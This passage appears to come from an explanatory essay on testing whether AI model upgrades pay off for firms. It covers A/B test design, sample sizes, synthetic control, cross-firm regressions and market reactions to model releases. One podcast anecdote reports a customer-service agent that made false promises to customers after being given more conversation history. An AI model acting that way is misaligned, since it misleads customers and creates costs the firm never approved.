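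Accounts will also be slow to show the effects of the newest models. A private company in the UK has nine months after the end of its financial year to file its accounts. If its year ends in December, the profit it earned with a model released in July 2026 may not become public until September 2027. By then the company will probably have replaced that model at least once.

### Have the gains not arrived yet, or are there none?

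Baslandze and colleagues think that workers already produce more and better output, and that revenue will catch up. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a related pattern, which they call the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a major new technology first has to train its staff, clean up its data and redesign its work. Accountants record most of this investment as a cost, so measured productivity dips before it rises.

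The same thing can happen to profit. Suppose a firm spends $200,000 in the first year reorganizing its work around AI, and then makes an extra $100,000 in profit each year after that. It recovers its costs by the end of the third year, but a researcher who looked only at the first year would conclude that AI loses money.

Some evidence supports a delay. In each of the four broad sectors in the finance chiefs' survey, the rise in output per worker reported for 2025 is about the same as the rise in revenue per worker expected for 2026. But the 2026 figure is a forecast. This panel has predicted its overall sales well in the past, but the part of sales that AI will add is harder to predict. McKinsey's respondents did poorly on a similar question. In 2025, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. Some of the extra output may also never raise revenue,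 because customers don't want more of it or because competition lowers its price.

For a typical firm, the costs also look too small to offset a large gain. The median firm in the finance chiefs' survey planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, less than 0.1% of median revenue. The survey probably misses much of the staff time spent on learning and reorganizing. If each of 118 employees spent 20 hours on this, at $50 an hour, that would add $118,000. The total would be about 0.3% of revenue, enough to offset a gain of about that size but not one of several percent.

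A J-curve is more plausible at firms that rebuild their work around AI. Nearly three-quarters of McKinsey's high performers said they had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of other respondents. This is consistent with reorganization eventually raising profit. The gap could also arise because profitable firms can better afford to reorganize, or because managers who approved an expensive redesign are inclined to credit it with higher profits.

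Researchers could distinguish a delayed gain from no gain by following the same firms for several years. If gains are delayed, firms that reorganized in 2023 should by now be earning more than similar firms that reorganized in 2025, and their spending on the change should have fallen. Each year the earlier group shows no gain, delay becomes a less convincing explanation. A quicker check is to compare the finance chiefs' forecast that AI would raise revenue per worker by 1.8% in 2026 with what they report at the end of the year. If they report 0.6% again and predict a larger gain for the next year, the forecast will look more like optimism than evidence of a delay.

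Delays also explain a missing effect less well when a firm upgrades its model than when it first adopts AI. When the support desk replaces one model with another in the same software, staff have little to relearn, so any gain should appear within weeks. The firm has to reorganize again only if it wants to use the new model differently, for example by letting it issue refunds that employees used to approve. In the $200,000 example, the firm needs two years of gains to recover its costs. If a new model makes each redesign obsolete after one year, the firm loses $100,000 on every round, even though each model is better than the last.

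## How can a firm test whether an upgrade pays?

A firm can run the new model alongside the old one, randomly assign work to each, and compare what each group costs and earns. Software companies call this an A/B test, and the largest of them run tens of thousands a year. At the support desk, which handles 100,000 tickets a month, such a test could show within a week which model resolves more tickets. Finding out whether the difference affects profit takes longer, because revenue varies widely between customers and payroll changes slowly.

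### Set the decision rule first

The desk could write down a claim that is specific enough to test, such as "the new model will raise contribution margin per ticket over four weeks, after staff time and all model fees," rather than "the new model is better." It also needs a rule for acting on the result. If the new model adds $0.10 in fees per ticket and each extra resolved ticket saves $6, the upgrade breaks even when the resolution rate rises by 1.7 percentage points. The desk might switch if the whole 95% confidence interval for the rise is above 1.7 points, keep the old model if the whole interval is below, and otherwise call the result undecided. If the desk tested only whether the rise was above zero, it could approve an upgrade that loses money.

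Wharton's *The Art Science of AB Testing for Business Decisions* (2023), a set of teaching slides, puts the choice of success measure, sample size and stopping rule before random assignment. Without a stopping rule, a manager who checks results daily and stops at the first good one will often mistake chance for a real improvement. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes a 54-day test of a new feature in a tool that designs app screens from written requests. After nine days, users with the feature seemed to be asking for more corrections than those without it, but over the full test the rate was about 38% in both groups.

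The 95% standard is a convention. Because a firm can usually switch back to the old model cheaply, it could reasonably accept weaker evidence for an upgrade than for a decision it can't undo, as long as it chooses the standard before it sees the data.

### Keep the old model running for a random share of the work

The same 54-day test shows why a before-and-after comparison is not enough. Midway through, the platform switched all users from a mix of models to a single newer one. Among users without the new feature, the share of tasks finished within a minute rose from 47% to 53%, and exports to other design software rose from 3.2 to 5.1 per 100 screens. The new model may have caused much of this, but traffic and the season had also changed, and no users had stayed on the old models for comparison.

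Suppliers often quote this kind of figure. In 2026, Intercom replaced the outside model behind the answers of Fin, its customer service agent, with its own model. The company reports in *The age of vertical models is here* that one large customer's resolution rate rose "overnight" from 68% to 75%. A sudden rise is better evidence than a gradual one, because seasonal changes are gradual. But the company mentions no control group, and it chose which customer to quote.

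The firm should also choose the comparison group at random instead of asking for volunteers. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random subset of one group of devices and let the owners of a similar group choose whether to use it. In the randomized group, the feature cut the chance of a targeted performance event by 43%. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, tried to reproduce that result from the volunteers, adjusting for how people used their devices and many other traits. Their best estimate was a 54% cut. The adjustments recovered the right answer on another outcome, but a firm that has only volunteers can't tell whether its adjustments have worked.

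Rerunning both models on last month's tickets is cheaper than a live test and can rule out a bad model before any customer uses it, but it can't show how customers would have responded to a different answer. Fergal Reid, who leads Intercom's AI work, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Customer Service Revolution* that even sophisticated offline tests can't replace large live ones.

### Ticket, customer, worker or team?

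The support desk can randomly assign each ticket to the old or new model and see which resolves more of them with the same customers and staff. This is the cheapest test, but it can assign costs to the wrong model. When the old model gives a bad answer, the customer writes again, angrier, and the new model may get that second ticket.

Randomizing customers avoids this, because each customer always gets the same model. The desk can then count repeat contacts and later purchases. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) reports such tests. Before testing began, the researchers checked that the groups had similar traffic and shares of cases passed to staff. The same staff handled difficult cases from both groups.

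When employees use the model themselves, to draft replies for example, the firm may have to randomly assign each worker to one model for all their work. The result then includes the effect of workers learning to use the new model. This design also prevents people from holding back tasks, which distorted METR's second trial. But METR warns that it makes some people more likely to refuse to take part and reduces the test's statistical power. Employees assigned to the old model might also paste tickets into their own subscription to the new one, so the firm shouldn't tell employees which model they have, where possible.

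If colleagues share work, one person's better draft can save another's time, so the firm should randomly assign whole teams to one model or the other. A tutorial on freeCodeCamp, a site for learning to code, recommends this for AI features that people use together. Only a team-level test can show whether managers cut overtime or move people to other work, because in the other designs the same team works with both models.

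### The same prompts, or the best set-up for each model?

If both models get the prompts and tools written for the old one, the test measures what the firm gains by swapping the model and changing nothing else. That is often less than the upgrade could deliver. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 1,893 people either DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3 and asked them to reproduce a picture in at least ten attempts. People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the picture. Running the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 produced only 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people adapting their prompts, although nobody had told them which model they had. Rewriting the prompts automatically wiped out 58% of the gain.

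The firm can instead compare the models using the best set-up for each, which measures the gain from upgrading after some tuning. It must then put the same effort into both. If engineers tune the new model's prompts for two weeks and leave the old model's prompts alone, the measured gain will include the effect of their work as well as the effect of the new model.

The software around a model, such as a coding agent, can matter as much as the prompts. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts late flights, and ran each combination of agent and model 52 times. Moving to a larger model from the same family helped one agent more than twice as much as it helped either of the other two. A firm should therefore test the new model in the software it will use.

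### Count all the costs

For each ticket, the desk should record all model fees, staff time, refunds and repeat contacts. The time engineers spend switching models is a one-off cost, which the desk can spread over the months it expects to use the new model.

Price lists are a poor substitute for these records. In a comparison by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the same job on the same model cost, at list prices, $0.08 through one agent and $1.86 through another. Most of the difference came from how much of the input the supplier had already stored and billed at a lower rate.

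Measures of success can also improve while the work gets worse for the business. On the podcast The Experimentation Edge, a guest from Fin described giving the agent more of the conversation history. The agent became more helpful but made more false promises to customers until the team changed the prompt. In another test, artificially slower replies got more positive feedback. A support desk that tracked only customer ratings would have approved both changes. If the agent had promised a refund that the firm had to honor, the loss would have appeared only in the firm's costs.

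The desk can combine all this into a contribution margin for each ticket, counting the cost of staff, the model and refunds. This margin is much less noisy than a customer's total spending, because most tickets cost the desk either about $6 or almost nothing.

### How many tickets does the test need?

The number needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × (σ₀² + σ₁²) / δ².

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of the outcome under the old and new models. The 7.85 comes from (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the models are equally good, one test in 20 will show a difference anyway. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a difference of size δ if it exists. When the two standard deviations are equal, the formula becomes roughly 16σ²/δ².

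For a yes-or-no outcome with rate *p*, σ² is *p*(1 − *p*). Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% therefore takes

7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560 tickets per group.

The desk receives that many tickets for both groups in about a day, though it should run the test for at least a full week because weekend tickets may differ. Showing that the upgrade pays takes about 3,500 tickets per group, because the desk has to distinguish a rise of 5 points from the break-even rise of 1.7, a gap of only 3.3 points.

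Differences between good models may be smaller. Intercom says its new model resolved 73.1% of issues, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4, according to VentureBeat. Detecting a two-percentage-point difference takes about 7,900 tickets per group, or five days of the desk's tickets for both groups combined.

The formula assumes that ticket outcomes are independent. If the desk randomizes workers rather than tickets, outcomes for the same worker are correlated, because a skilled worker resolves more tickets with either model. The desk then has to multiply the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of tickets per worker and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same worker. With 100 tickets per worker and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 5.95, which raises the required sample from 1,560 tickets to about 9,300. The table uses the same calculation, with invented but plausible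 correlations.

| What the desk randomizes | Tickets per unit | Correlation | Tickets per group | Units per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 1 | – | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| Customers | 2 | 0.30 | 2,030 | 1,015 |
| Workers | 100 | 0.05 | 9,300 | 93 |
| Teams | 1,000 | 0.02 | 32,800 | 33 |

More tickets per worker don't help much, because the test would need 78 workers per group even if each handled an unlimited number. A desk with 60 employees could instead have each of them use both models, in alternate weeks and random order. Comparing each worker's results on the two models brings the requirement back to around 1,500 tickets per model, if the new model helps most workers by a similar amount and habits from one week don't carry over into the next.

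A test that is too small can miss a real effect, and any significant win it does show may well be false. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, discuss a published test in which 12 of 75 visitors to a new web page became customers, against 3 of 82 for the old one. The conversion rate rose 337%, with a p-value of about 0.01. They calculate that the test had about 3% power, meaning a 3% chance of detecting a realistic effect. Even if a third of such changes work, a significant win in a test that weak would be false 63% of the time. With 80% power, the figure would be about 6%.

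Small samples also mislead in tests of agents. In the flight experiment, the larger model was clearly better on average, but the smaller model won 28% of comparisons based on one run of each. Detecting the difference reliably took about 21 runs of each model.

Detecting a change in a customer's whole contribution margin is far harder. Suppose the margin averages $50 a month per customer, with a standard deviation of $200. A 1% change is $0.50, and detecting it takes 7.85 × 2 × 200² / 0.50² ≈ 2.5 million customers per group. If the firm adjusts for each customer's margin in earlier months, and the correlation with the current month's margin is 0.7, the number falls to about 1.3 million. The support upgrade would change the margin by much less than 1%. It gains $0.20 a ticket, so if the average customer submits a ticket every other month, it adds $0.10 a month per customer. Detecting that without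 the adjustment would take 63 million customers per group.

### Measure each link and multiply

Since few firms have millions of customers, most should measure each link from capability to profit separately and multiply the results. At the desk, the firm should measure the rise in the resolution rate and *s*, the share of freed staff time that it turns into money.

Suppose a test with 10,000 tickets per group finds a rise of 5 points, with a standard error of 0.7. At 12 minutes a ticket, the upgrade frees 1,000 staff hours a month. The manager finds that overtime has fallen by 400 hours and that 200 hours have moved to work that customers pay for, so *s* is 0.6. Comparing teams suggests a standard error of about 0.1. The estimated gain is

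0.05 × $6 × 0.6 − $0.10 = $0.08 per ticket,

or $8,000 a month.

The firm also needs to account for the uncertainty in both estimates. The standard errors are 14% of the first estimate and 17% of the second. If the two errors are independent, the firm can square these percentages, add them and take the square root, which gives a standard error of about 22%, or 4 cents, for the $0.18 saving. The 95% interval for the net gain runs from almost nothing to 16 cents a ticket, even though the new model clearly resolved more tickets in the test. Perfect data on the resolution rate would only narrow the interval to between 2 and 14 cents. The desk would learn more from tracking overtime in more teams than from testing more tickets.

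Multiplication also requires two assumptions that statisticians discuss when they use short-term results to predict long-term ones. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) calls them surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that the upgrade affects profit only through the links the firm has measured. If the new model's tone drives some customers to a competitor, the desk records a resolved ticket and misses the lost sales. Comparability means that a link measured in one setting holds in another. Managers who found a use for the first 1,000 freed hours may not find one for the next 1,000.

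Estimating the links from ordinary business records is risky. Customers whose tickets get resolved may spend more because they were happier to begin with. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the experience of 26 experts on testing from 15 online platforms and four universities, cites a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora. There, several methods based on such records often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign. A firm that has run experiments on resolution rates should use those instead.

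### Does the upgrade pay only after reorganization?

A firm that tests a new model only in its current workflow can reject an upgrade that would pay in a different one. The desk could check for this with a two-by-two design, testing the old and new models in both the old workflow and a redesigned one. Suppose the redesign lets the model issue small refunds that staff now approve. The table gives invented results as the change in contribution margin per ticket, relative to the old model in the old workflow.

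| | Old workflow | Redesigned workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | $0 | −$0.05 |
| New model | −$0.04 | +$0.25 |

Here the upgrade alone loses 4 cents, because the freed time goes unused. The redesign alone loses 5 cents, because the old model issues too many wrong refunds. Together they gain 25 cents. The new model is worth 30 cents more than the old one in the redesigned workflow, but 4 cents less in the old workflow. The redesign therefore adds 34 cents to the value of the upgrade, a difference statisticians call an interaction.

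If the bottom right cell had been −$0.09, the combined loss would have been the sum of the two separate losses, and reorganizing would not have made the upgrade profitable. If the redesign had gained 25 cents a ticket with either model, the firm should have reorganized and kept the cheaper model. These figures exclude the cost of the redesign itself. If the redesign cost $100,000, a firm gaining 25 cents a ticket on 100,000 tickets a month would recover that cost in four months.

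An interaction is harder to detect than a simple difference because its estimate combines the noise of four groups. To detect an interaction of 5 points in the resolution rate, the desk would need about 12,500 tickets in total, four times as many as in the basic test.

A team can't easily follow two workflows at once, so the desk would assign workflows to whole teams and models to tickets within each team. Comparing the two models within each team cancels out permanent differences between teams. The number of teams still limits the test. There are only 20 ways to choose three of six teams for the redesign. Even if the redesign made no difference to the upgrade's value, the three teams that gained most from the upgrade would all get the redesign one time in 20. With eight teams, four of which get the redesign, that chance falls to one in 70.

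### When everyone upgrades at once

Suppliers and IT departments often move all users to a new model on the same day. If the firm has any control over the schedule, it should upgrade in waves. For example, the desk could divide its staff into eight teams, draw lots for the order, and upgrade two teams every fortnight. Until the last wave, the teams still waiting show what would have happened without the upgrade. This works if the waiting teams don't change their behavior in anticipation and don't benefit from the upgraded teams' work. After six weeks every team has the new model, so the test can't measure effects that take longer to appear.

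If managers chose which teams upgraded first, those teams may have differed from the others from the start. Synthetic control tries to correct for this by comparing the upgraded group with a weighted average of groups still on the old model. The analyst chooses weights that aren't negative and add up to one, so that the average matches the upgraded group's results before the change as closely as possible. The weights then stay fixed, and the gap that opens between the upgraded group and the average after the upgrade is the estimated effect.

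The method relies on three assumptions. A mix of the other groups must match the upgraded group's past results, which is impossible if, say, that group always had the highest resolution rate. The upgrade must not affect the groups that are still waiting. No other change, such as a price rise in one region, may affect only one set of groups.

Synthetic control can give a wrong estimate even when these assumptions hold, as a worked example on freeCodeCamp shows. The example simulates 50,000 users in 50 workspaces, half of which get a new model in week 20. The simulation sets the true effect at a rise of 5 percentage points in completed tasks. Synthetic control estimates 8.3 points, with a 95% interval that starts at 5.1 and so narrowly excludes the true effect.

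The usual checks don't catch the error. One is a placebo test, which treats each of the 25 waiting workspaces in turn as if it had received the upgrade. None shows a gap as large as 8.3 points. Another drops each important workspace in turn, and the estimate stays between 7.4 and 9.5. These checks show that the gap is unlikely to be chance and doesn't depend on one workspace, but neither is much help in judging its exact size. With 25 workspaces to weight and only 20 weeks of history, the method can easily match random fluctuations in the past. A plain before-and-after comparison gives 5.15 points here, but only by luck.

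Synthetic control also needs a group that kept the old model. If the whole firm upgraded at once, it would have to compare itself with other firms, whose data it rarely has.

Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, proposes a method for that case. Tribbia works at Google, and his estimator uses the fact that a model isn't equally good at everything. First, the analyst rates each version of the model on each type of task, such as coding or writing. He then calculates how each user divided their time between those tasks during a period before the upgrade, and keeps these shares fixed. The quality that a user experiences is

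quality = Σ (share of use in a category × the version's rating in that category).

Finally, he compares users on the same version, adjusting for their subscription and earlier activity. If those with higher experienced quality use the product on more days, he attributes the difference to quality. Because these users all have the same version, news coverage or advertising that affects everyone equally doesn't distort the comparison. He keeps the shares fixed because people may move towards tasks the new model does better, which would confuse the effect of quality with its cause.

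Tribbia has tested the estimator only on simulated data, with 100,000 users, three versions and a true effect of 1. The raw estimate was 0.87, which is too low because a few weeks of use give only a rough measure of what someone normally does. After a correction for this, a similar estimate was 1.02, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.11. Without controls for the version, the estimate was 0.63. The correction can also introduce error, as it did for session length, where the raw estimate was almost exactly right and the corrected one was too high.

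The method relies on the assumption that no hidden trait affects both what people use the model for and how their engagement changes over time. If programmers were going to use AI more every month anyway, the method would wrongly attribute that increase to the model's coding skill.

This assumption is stronger than uneven improvement suggests. In Tribbia's simulation, the rating for coding rose from 3.50 to 4.41 and the rating for creative writing rose from 2.79 to 3.77. If one user spends 80% of her time on coding and 20% on writing, and another does the reverse, their experienced quality rises by almost the same amount, 0.92 and 0.97 points. But the first user's quality is about 0.4 points higher than the second's throughout. The estimator therefore relies mostly on lasting differences between programmers and writers, who may differ in many other ways. A firm would have better evidence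 if it compared each user's change in quality with the change in that user's results. This comparison requires an upgrade that improves some tasks much more than others.

The method measures engagement, but the desk could apply the same logic to cost per ticket. If the new model is much better at handling disputed charges but no better at address changes, teams that handle many disputes should save more after the upgrade. If all teams save the same amount, something other than the model is probably responsible.

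### How these tests go wrong

Spillovers occur when one group's model affects the other group's results. If the new model resolves more tickets, the staff who serve both groups have a shorter queue, so the old model's customers also wait less and the test misses part of the benefit. A change in the old model's results when the test begins is a sign of spillover. To measure it, the firm could give the new model 10% of tickets at some sites and 90% at others, then compare results on the old model's tickets between the two sets of sites.

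People can also react to a change because it is new. If so, the gap shrinks from week to week, so the desk should plot weekly results as well as the overall average. At Pinterest, a change to how the app displayed notification badges raised daily users by 7% at first, but the effect later settled at 2.5%. With a model upgrade, the gap may grow instead as people learn what the new model can do. In either case, the later weeks are a better guide to the lasting effect.

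Most A/B tests last two weeks or less, which is usually long enough to get the direction right. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But Sigerson and colleagues also list cases where the early result later reversed, particularly when a change affected quality. When Microsoft's search engine, Bing, deliberately gave some users worse results, those users put more effort into their searches at first, then gradually came back less often. Similarly, a support model that closes tickets quickly with poor answers could look good for a month. The warning signs are repeat contacts or cancellations that are still rising when the test ends.

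To catch slow effects, the desk could leave 5% of customers on the old model for six months after everyone else has switched. If the new model really gains $0.20 a ticket, this costs about $1,000 a month in lost savings. The desk would also have to maintain two systems, which many companies find so much trouble that they keep such groups only for their most important changes. The supplier may also withdraw the old model before the six months are over.

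Improvements measured on old data can also shrink on newer data. In the flight experiment, the agents tuned their programs using data from 2005 and 2006. On flights from 2007, the programs kept only a third of their improvement, and the larger model's advantage shrank by about half. A firm that uses a model to build something it will keep using, such as a sales forecast, should check the result again on data that arrives after the test.

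People may also leave the test or work around it. The desk can check the size of the groups. If it assigns 20,000 tickets at random with equal odds and ends up with 10,300 in one group and 9,700 in the other, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The software may have dropped tickets when the old model was slow to answer, for example. The desk should also analyze each ticket by the model it was assigned, even if an employee used the other one, because otherwise employees' choices replace the random assignment.

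Saved time that nobody uses is the hardest problem to notice, because every measure of the model's performance looks good. It shows up as unchanged paid hours, overtime and billable work. Before the test, the desk's manager should therefore list the overtime shifts or vacancies that the upgrade is supposed to make unnecessary. Three months later, he can check whether the firm still pays for those shifts or still needs to fill those vacancies.

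## How can the claim be tested across many firms?

Comparing the profits of heavy and light AI users mostly shows which firms choose to use AI. In Yotzov and colleagues' UK sample, for example, firms that used AI tended to be larger and more productive. Adjusting for known differences often isn't enough. In Young and Dillon's Windows study, people who chose to switch on the feature already used their computers more often and more intensively. After adjusting for recorded traits, the estimate was still too high, perhaps because those traits explained almost none of the variation in the outcome. Company accounts contain even less information about what makes a firm successful, such as the quality of its managers.

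Upgrades are even harder to study because most customers can use a new model the day it comes out, which leaves few similar firms without it for comparison.

### Comparing firms by the work they do

Tribbia's idea of using a model's uneven quality to compare users also works for firms. If a release mainly improves contract review, a law firm should gain more than a builder, even though both get access on the same day. A researcher can measure how much each firm's work depends on the skills that improved in the model, then test whether margins change more at the firms that depend on them most.

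In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2024), Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues built a measure of this kind for US listed companies. They had a language model judge whether ChatGPT could help with each of 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations. They then used workers' public profiles to estimate how many people each company employed in each occupation. Industry explains only 31% of the differences between firms on this measure, so researchers can also compare firms within an industry.

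Their measure captures exposure to AI in general. For an upgrade, the task scores have to capture the difference between two models:

Uᵢ = Σ (share of firm i's payroll spent on task k × rise in the model's success rate on task k).

Suppose the success rate on contract review rises by 20 percentage points and nothing else changes. A law firm that spends half its payroll on contract review has an exposure of 10 points, and a builder that spends 5% has an exposure of 1 point. The payroll shares should date from before the release, as in Tribbia's method. The researcher should also fix the task scores before seeing any of the firms' later accounts.

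The regression is then

marginᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + β(Uᵢ × Aₜ) + θₜGᵢ + εᵢₜ.

The left side is firm i's operating profit in period t as a percentage of revenue. The firm effect αᵢ absorbs anything permanent about the firm, and the period effect λₜ absorbs anything that affects all firms equally, such as a recession. Aₜ is 0 before the release and 1 after it, and εᵢₜ is the remaining variation. The main result is β, the extra change in margin for each point of exposure.

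Gᵢ is the firm's exposure to AI in general, and including it keeps the effect of adoption out of β. Law firms may still be learning to use AI, so their margins might have risen even with the old model. θₜ removes that trend because it can differ in every period. If U and G rank firms in the same order, the regression can't separate the effect of the better model from the effect of adoption, so the test needs a release that improves some AI-suited tasks much more than others.

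Leaving G aside, suppose margins rise from 10.0% to 10.5% at highly exposed firms and from 8.0% to 8.3% at other firms. The estimated effect is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 percentage points.

New models arrive every few months, while company accounts cover a quarter or a year, so the researcher can use a running score instead of a single before-and-after comparison. The score weights the current model's success rate on each task by the share of the firm's payroll spent on that task. The most promising releases to study are those that visibly changed people's work, as Opus 4.5 seems to have done for developers.

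Eisfeldt and colleagues ran a simpler version of this regression on 22,403 quarterly company results from 2022 to late 2024. After ChatGPT's release, gross profit rose by 0.13 percentage points of total assets for each standard deviation of exposure. For a company with $1 billion in assets, that is $1.3 million a quarter. Revenue did not change significantly, and employers advertised fewer jobs in exposed occupations, so the gain probably came from lower labor costs.

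This study is the closest thing so far to a test of the claim across many firms, but it measures AI adoption rather than improvements in the models. Its single "after" period starts with ChatGPT and includes GPT-4 and later models. Gross profit leaves out overheads such as head-office salaries and probably many AI subscriptions. Some technology firms cut staff in 2023 for reasons unrelated to AI, which could produce a similar pattern.

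### Assumptions and placebo tests

The regression assumes that without the release, margins at more and less exposed firms would have changed by the same amount, after allowing for general AI exposure. Researchers can't check this directly, but they can look at the years before the release. If the margin gap between the two groups was already growing, or if an invented release date a year earlier also produces an "effect", the assumption is doubtful.

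The release date must also be unrelated to the firms' prospects. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) proposes a similar test for investment funds, comparing those that rely on text analysis with others around each model release. It assumes that progress in AI research, not conditions in financial markets, determines the dates. That assumption is reasonable for most firms, although a developer might time a launch to suit large customers.

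Another assumption is that one firm's upgrade doesn't affect the others. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* treats its estimates as lower bounds because spillovers shrink the gap between groups. Among competing firms, however, spillovers can also widen the gap. In the earlier pricing example, firms that upgraded still earned $20 a unit, while the one that didn't dropped to $16. The regression would show a gain of $4 a unit, although no firm earned more than before the release. The researcher therefore has to check whether the exposed firms' margins rose or their rivals' fell.

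Exposed firms must also actually upgrade. If only half of them do, β will be about half the effect on those that did.

Placebo tests can reveal other causes of higher margins. A release that improves only image generation should not raise margins at firms that review contracts. Exposure to something irrelevant should not predict the result either. For example, *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a study of share prices, replaced companies' mentions of generative AI with mentions of tariffs and found no significant effect.

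### Bans, outages and unequal access

Sometimes an outside event cuts off some firms' access to a model, which allows a more direct comparison. On March 31, 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the data protection authority ruled against it, and restored access on April 28. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. Shares of the more exposed Italian firms did about 9% worse during the ban. Those shares had not dropped similarly when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy in 2022, which suggests they weren't simply more sensitive to bad news about the country.

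The 9% fall is too large to be explained by four weeks of lost work. If a company is worth 20 times its annual profit, losing all its profit for four weeks costs about 0.4% of its value. Investors may have feared lasting restrictions, since the shares did not recover notably in the two months after access returned. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal and found that the ChatGPT ban also cut the Italians' output by 6.4%. They measured output by new projects, commits and pull requests, not profit. They also cite earlier research that compared only the four days before and after the ban and found no significant overall effect. Some Italians could have reached ChatGPT through a virtual private network or used another model, so a study like this needs evidence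 that AI use fell. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used software that detects AI-written text, and their results suggested that Italian financial analysts did use less AI.

Outages are even shorter, so they suit outcomes that react at once, such as trading. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used ChatGPT outages to show that many investors rely on it when they trade. Xiaoxue He, in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, used five-minute data and found that small investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages. Outages are less useful for studying quarterly profit, because an accountant who loses ChatGPT for two hours can do the work later that day and leave the quarter's profit unchanged.

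The bans and outages in these studies measure the adoption effect, because they cut firms off from ChatGPT altogether. Measuring the effect of an upgrade requires an event that keeps the new model from firms but leaves them the old one. A delayed regional release can do this if firms in the region already use the previous version. The late release of Google's chatbot Bard in the European Union, in July 2023, doesn't qualify, because Bard was a rival to ChatGPT there and not a new version of a chatbot firms already used.

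Limited early access to a new model comes closer to a good test. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 40 companies, including Microsoft and Google, access to Claude Mythos, according to Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic's new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026). Companies like these already had older models, so comparing them with firms that lacked access would measure the effect of a better model rather than of AI in general. But Anthropic chose the companies, and 40 are too few to detect a realistic change in profit. The comparison would be much better if a developer chose early users at random from several thousand applicants.

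Researchers can also measure the effect of an upgrade when a developer retires an old model. Customers still using it have to switch by a date they didn't choose, so researchers can compare them with customers that have already switched. But the firms that switch late may be those with little to gain, and many will switch before the deadline.

Price changes are harder to classify. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best and cost around a thirtieth as much to run. For a firm already using OpenAI's best model, DeepSeek offered a lower price but no upgrade. For a firm that had found such models too expensive, it could have led to either adoption or an upgrade. In his preliminary paper, Zhao found that US companies that had discussed generative AI with investors gained 1.2% in value relative to others over six trading days,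 while AI developers and their hardware suppliers lost 4.6%. Donald Trump's inauguration, on the same day as the release, could also have affected share prices, but a placebo test with election-related words found nothing significant.

### Why share prices can't settle it

Share prices react within days, so researchers can study many releases. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) examines 29 releases from leading developers and 36 from others. In the five trading days after a leading developer's release, firms highly exposed to AI gained 1.7% more than the least exposed. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduced the gap to 0.9%, which is only weakly significant. The response to other developers' releases was smaller.

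Borri and colleagues measured a firm's exposure by how closely its share price had moved with growth in AI use on OpenRouter. This measure provides little information about the work the firm does. Retailers have the highest average exposure, technology firms are close to zero, and existing measures based on occupations explain less than 2% of the variation in exposure across occupations. AI use also tends to jump when a model comes out, so we could expect shares that rise with AI use to rise around releases.

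The larger problem is that a share price reflects the profit investors expect over many years, and it moves when their expectations change. If investors expect a release to add $10 million a year to a company's profit and then learn that it will add $6 million, the share price falls even though profit will rise. If they had expected $6 million from the start, the price wouldn't move.

Share prices can also move before a firm can use the model. Software shares fell on April 9, 2026, after Anthropic held Claude Mythos back from general release. Earlier in the year, financial services shares fell on the day Anthropic launched an updated Claude for financial work, according to Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026). After a similar fall in software shares, the market analyst Ed Yardeni wrote that it was "too soon to tell how useful the new tools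 will be", Good Morning America reported.

Falling long-term interest rates can also lift share prices, even if investors expect no extra profit, because they raise the present value of future profits. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the time of 30 major model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. This reaction reflects beliefs about the whole economy, and they show that it has several possible explanations, including lower expected growth.

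Their method is still useful for studying margins. To check whether chance could explain the fall in yields, they compared the real release dates with randomly chosen dates in the same calendar years. A researcher studying only a few releases could do the same with company accounts, although quarterly data allow far fewer alternative dates.

### How many firms would it take?

Profit varies so much that even a well-designed study could miss the effect. Suppose yearly changes in operating margin have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and an upgrade raises margins by 0.2 points more at highly exposed firms. By the formula used for the support desk, detecting this takes

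7.85 × (5² + 5²) / 0.2² ≈ 9,800 firms per group.

Eisfeldt and colleagues' sample averaged about 2,000 firms per quarter. A comparison of two groups of 1,000 firms could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 points or more.

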